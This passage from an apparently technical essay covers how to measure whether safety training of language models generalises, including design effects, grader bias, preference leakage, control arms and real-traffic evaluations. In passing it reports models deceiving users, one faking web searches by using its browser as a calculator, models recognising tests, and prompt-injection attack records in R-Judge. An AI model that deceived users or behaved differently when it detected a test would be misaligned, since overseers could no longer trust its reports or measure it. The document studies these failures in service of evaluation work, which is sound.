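| Recipes | Items per recipe | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.069 |

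A hundred items spread over ten recipes give a better estimate than a million items from one.

This calculation assumes that the recipes are independent. If all ten use the same generator, their gains will tend to be high or low together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

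Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a group and $\bar n$ the average group size. If the ten recipes form one group with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so they reduce the first term only as much as 2.7 independent recipes would.

The team must also estimate $\sigma_b$ from only a few recipes. *GYROval* warns that the usual methods for grouped data understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. One remedy is to average the gain within each recipe and use the wider intervals of the $t$ distribution. With the standard errors in the table, a 95% interval then extends about 11 points either way for ten recipes and 24 points for four. Four recipes are therefore enough to reveal a strong dependence on the template, but not to estimate the average gain precisely.

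*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. Teams that prefer standard methods can use *evalci* (2026), a standalone Python library that computes grouped standard errors and estimates how many items a comparison needs.

Repeated runs add further work, particularly for agents, whose scores vary from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that a typical test needs about 9 runs per agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one.

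The same arithmetic applies to graders. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave to other models' answers. A single grader may favour some models over others, and more items can't average that out. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance from real differences between models and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance from such favouritism, the reliability of the scores can't exceed

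$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

with one grader. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, two graders with 30 items were as reliable as one grader with 77. At a slightly higher target, no number of items was enough for one grader.

The grading method also matters. When Anand's graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986, where 1 is perfect. But a model then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a team should show each pair in both orders. Anand also found that an online service had returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of repeated calls, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

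### Control arms

Each recipe should include some items that call for the opposite response. In a sycophancy recipe, half of the users can be right, with the same range of tone and wording as the users who are wrong. The matrix should then record how much training changes the difference between how often the model disagrees with users who are wrong and how often it disagrees with users who are right.

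The team also needs other versions of the training, or arms, to find out what caused a gain. One arm uses the same prompts with wrong answers and another uses the same amount of ordinary chat data. Suppose the gains on an independent recipe are as follows:

| Training arm | Invented gain |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 18 |
| Wrong answers to the same prompts | 11 |
| Ordinary chat data | 9 |

A team with only the first arm would credit all 18 points to its anti-sycophancy data. Ordinary chat data produces half of that, and wrong answers produce slightly more than half, so the lesson in the anti-sycophancy data probably accounts for 7 to 9 points. In the experiment with bloggers' gender, true and false answers had nearly identical effects on most tests, so the same calculation would have given close to zero.

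Training on wrong answers can also make a model worse. Bad medical advice, for example, makes some models misbehave on unrelated subjects, so a comparison with the wrong-answer arm alone would overstate the benefit of good advice. A second comparison, with the chat arm, guards against this. OpenAI's study of alignment documents had a similar pair of controls.

### Graders related to the training data

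A grader can favour a trained model because the two have a common source. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other.

Let $W_{ii}$ be the share of comparisons that copy $i$ wins when the judge is the model that wrote its training data, and $\bar W_i$ the average of that share and the share it wins with the other copy's source as judge. For copies $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

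$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

If each copy won 62% of comparisons with its own source as judge and 38% with the other, the score would be 24%. For copies of Mistral 7B trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, the average scores on two chat benchmarks were:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
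| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect nearly vanished when the two sources were GPT-4o and Llama, and it was much weaker (5.2%) when the copies learned from preferences between pairs of answers instead of imitating answers. It tended to be larger on subjective questions than on those with a definite answer, such as maths problems. Judgements of tone, honesty or harm may therefore be especially prone to it, though Li and colleagues measured general answer quality, not safety.

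Much of the favouritism seems to come from style. In a later check with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking the judges to spot the problem wouldn't help much, because they did about as well as guessing when trying to recognise models trained on their own answers, though a small classifier could tell the three kinds of copy apart 82.4% of the time.

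The grader and the generator of at least one test should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the training data. The model under test shouldn't write its own test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) and *Silencer* (2025) both study how a benchmark can favour the model that generated it. Using a different family removes the closest connections, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because language models from different companies can share writing habits.

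### A final test

The team will probably try several datasets and settings and keep the best. The tests used to make that choice become part of the development process, even if no test item enters the training data. Anthropic repeatedly used its honeypots to compare datasets, so the winning dataset's score on them was probably a little inflated.

The team should therefore hold back at least one recipe until it has chosen its method. Ideally, someone else builds this recipe from a plain description of the trait, without seeing the training items. The team runs the resulting test once, on the chosen model and all the control arms, and reports the result whatever it is. If the result leads to another round of training, the next final test needs a new recipe.

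### ATBench and the meaning of "real"

*ATBench* rightly tests whether a model trained on synthetic data learns about safety or about the generator. The developers trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,000 generated agent records, then tested it on R-Judge, which they describe as "built from real agent interaction records". The model's accuracy at judging whether agents had acted safely rose from 81.0% to 87.6%.

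But most of R-Judge is not a record of agents in real use. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, explain that visible risks were rare in the agents of the time, so they took most of their records from earlier safety research:

| Source | Records | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 414 | Attack scenarios that GPT-4 helped to write |
| ToolEmu | 81 | GPT-4 plays the part of the tools |
| AgentMonitor | 24 | A study of monitoring agents |
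| New records | 55 | People, with help from ChatGPT |

The counts given for R-Judge add up to 574, although the stated total is 569. People checked the records and labelled each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge therefore comes from an independent recipe, with different generators and annotators, but it is still much closer to the training recipe than real use is. Both collections also lay out most records in the same way, as a sequence of thoughts, actions and tool results.

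The 414 InjecAgent records in R-Judge also repeat a small set of user tasks. According to *InjecAgent* (2024), its 1,054 test cases come from pairing 17 user tasks with 62 attacks, so the 414 records involve at most 17 different user tasks, with an average of at least 24 records per task. If records with the same task had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be about 3.3, and the 414 records would provide about as much information as 124 independent ones.

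The 6.6-point gain is still evidence that the training taught something beyond one generator's habits. However, *ATBench* doesn't report how much the trained model improved at telling safe from unsafe records on its own items. It reports a different skill there, diagnosing what went wrong, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio. It also had no control arm. Training on the same records with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain came from practice with long records and the answer format.

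### Evaluations from real traffic

Tests built from conversations with real users avoid the template and the generator altogether. For its production deception evaluation, used in its study of alignment documents, OpenAI chose ChatGPT conversations in which models reliably deceived the user, then had the model under test write the next reply. Choosing conversations this way produces many failures to study, but it can't show how common they are.

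Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then searched the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they repeated the search on real traffic to check their predictions. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

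For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 of 13 right, little better than chance at predicting the direction in which ordinary behaviour would change. Difficult prompts may still be better at exposing serious failures.

Real conversations also largely solve the problem of models detecting tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every kind of traditional evaluation. A gain on simulated conversations is therefore much less likely to depend on their looking like tests.

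The predictions were weaker for exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was for a trick in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users ask.

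Other limits are harder to engineer away:

- A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.
- An agent's actions depend on files and websites that may have changed, and it would be dangerous to let an untested model act on live systems.
- Users find new uses for a more capable model, so old conversations don't cover everything it will face.
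- A grader still has to recognise the misbehaviour, so this part of the recipe remains.

OpenAI made some progress on the second problem by giving a model access to the original conversation and code and having it imitate the tools. When another model was asked to pick out the real record from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Most teams don't have private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations per model to predict which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave less, and they were right in 63.9% of comparisons. Their estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A small team could run its original and trained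 models on the same WildChat conversations and compare the replies. The team could probably see if training halved a fault that occurs 35 times in 100,000 replies, but it would need a more targeted test for one that occurs only twice.

Real incidents can supply that targeted test. After safety incidents with a model that works for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into evaluations. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring at the time, so part of the improvement may have come from the new monitoring.

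### When a same-recipe test is enough

A same-recipe test can be sufficient if the recipe covers the cases the model will meet. Odunlami and colleagues state this condition precisely for classifiers. Let $P$ be the distribution of real cases and $Q$ the distribution of synthetic ones, and suppose the right answer to a given case is the same in both. Then every group of cases $A$ that occurs in reality must also be possible in the synthetic data:

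$$Q(A) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(A) = 0$$

It also matters how rare those cases are in the synthetic data. If no kind of case is more than $C$ times as common in reality, then

$$\text{excess error on } P \;\le\; C \times \text{excess error on } Q,$$

where excess error is the error beyond what the best possible classifier would make. Suppose pushback occurs in 20% of real cases but 1% of synthetic ones, and the data otherwise match. Then $C$ is 20, and a model with an excess error of 0.5% on the synthetic data can have at most 10% in reality. If the synthetic data contain no pushback at all, there is no such limit.

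Most safety recipes fail this condition, because a template gives zero probability to nearly everything a real user might write. Odunlami and colleagues suggest checking for this by training a classifier to tell real cases from synthetic ones. Their classifier succeeded almost perfectly on images, and a similar one did on Kumar, Smith and Yadav's safety prompts. Such a result is a warning, not proof of failure. The theorem covers only classifiers with two possible answers, but it gives a good reason to train on several recipes, because together they cover more kinds of case.

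The condition can hold when the input format is known and fixed. If a company's model reads only one standard complaint form and marks each complaint as urgent or not, a random sample of past forms is a fair test of how it will do on future ones. The company would need to test again if it changed the form or its customers began to complain about different things.

When training targets a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, a test on fresh examples of that jailbreak supports the claim that the model now resists it. The test should also include harmless requests that look similar.

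A same-recipe test is a good first check that training worked at all. If the score doesn't change on items like those in the training data, there may be a bug, too little data or a bad learning rate, and there is little point in running wider tests. The exception is a model that already does well on those items, as GPT-4.1 did on the quiz questions before its honesty training.

### What wider tests cost, and what they can't settle

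Writing a new recipe takes more work than generating another hundred items from an old one. If setting up a recipe costs as much as $c$ items, the number of items per recipe that gives the most precision for the money is

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{c}.$$

With the standard deviations used above, a recipe that costs as much as 900 items should have about 100 items, and one that costs as much as 100 items should have about 33. Writing thousands of items for each recipe is therefore rarely worthwhile, even when recipes are expensive.

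A small pilot can show which parts of a test are worth varying. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran one on 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with five prompts and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

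A more basic objection is that no finite set of recipes represents a trait such as honesty. People can lie in endless ways, and a team will build recipes only for those it has thought of. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, partly answers this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory is about how far a score carries over to other conditions that the researcher would consider equally acceptable. Someone still has to decide which conditions those are, because they can't be determined statistically. A team can at least list beforehand what it counts as tests of honesty, so that others can object to the list or add to it.

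Even for the recipes on such a list, a gain on every recipe tested is weaker evidence than it seems. If a team draws ten recipes at random from a large pool and finds a gain on all ten, the share of recipes in the pool without a gain could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. In practice, teams choose recipes that come easily to mind rather than at random, so the true share could be higher.

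A failure is more informative than a success. If a model stops lying in nine settings but still lies in the tenth, the gain isn't fully general, provided the tenth test can detect an improvement. An average over all ten would hide this, so the team should publish the worst result and the full matrix of results along with the mean.
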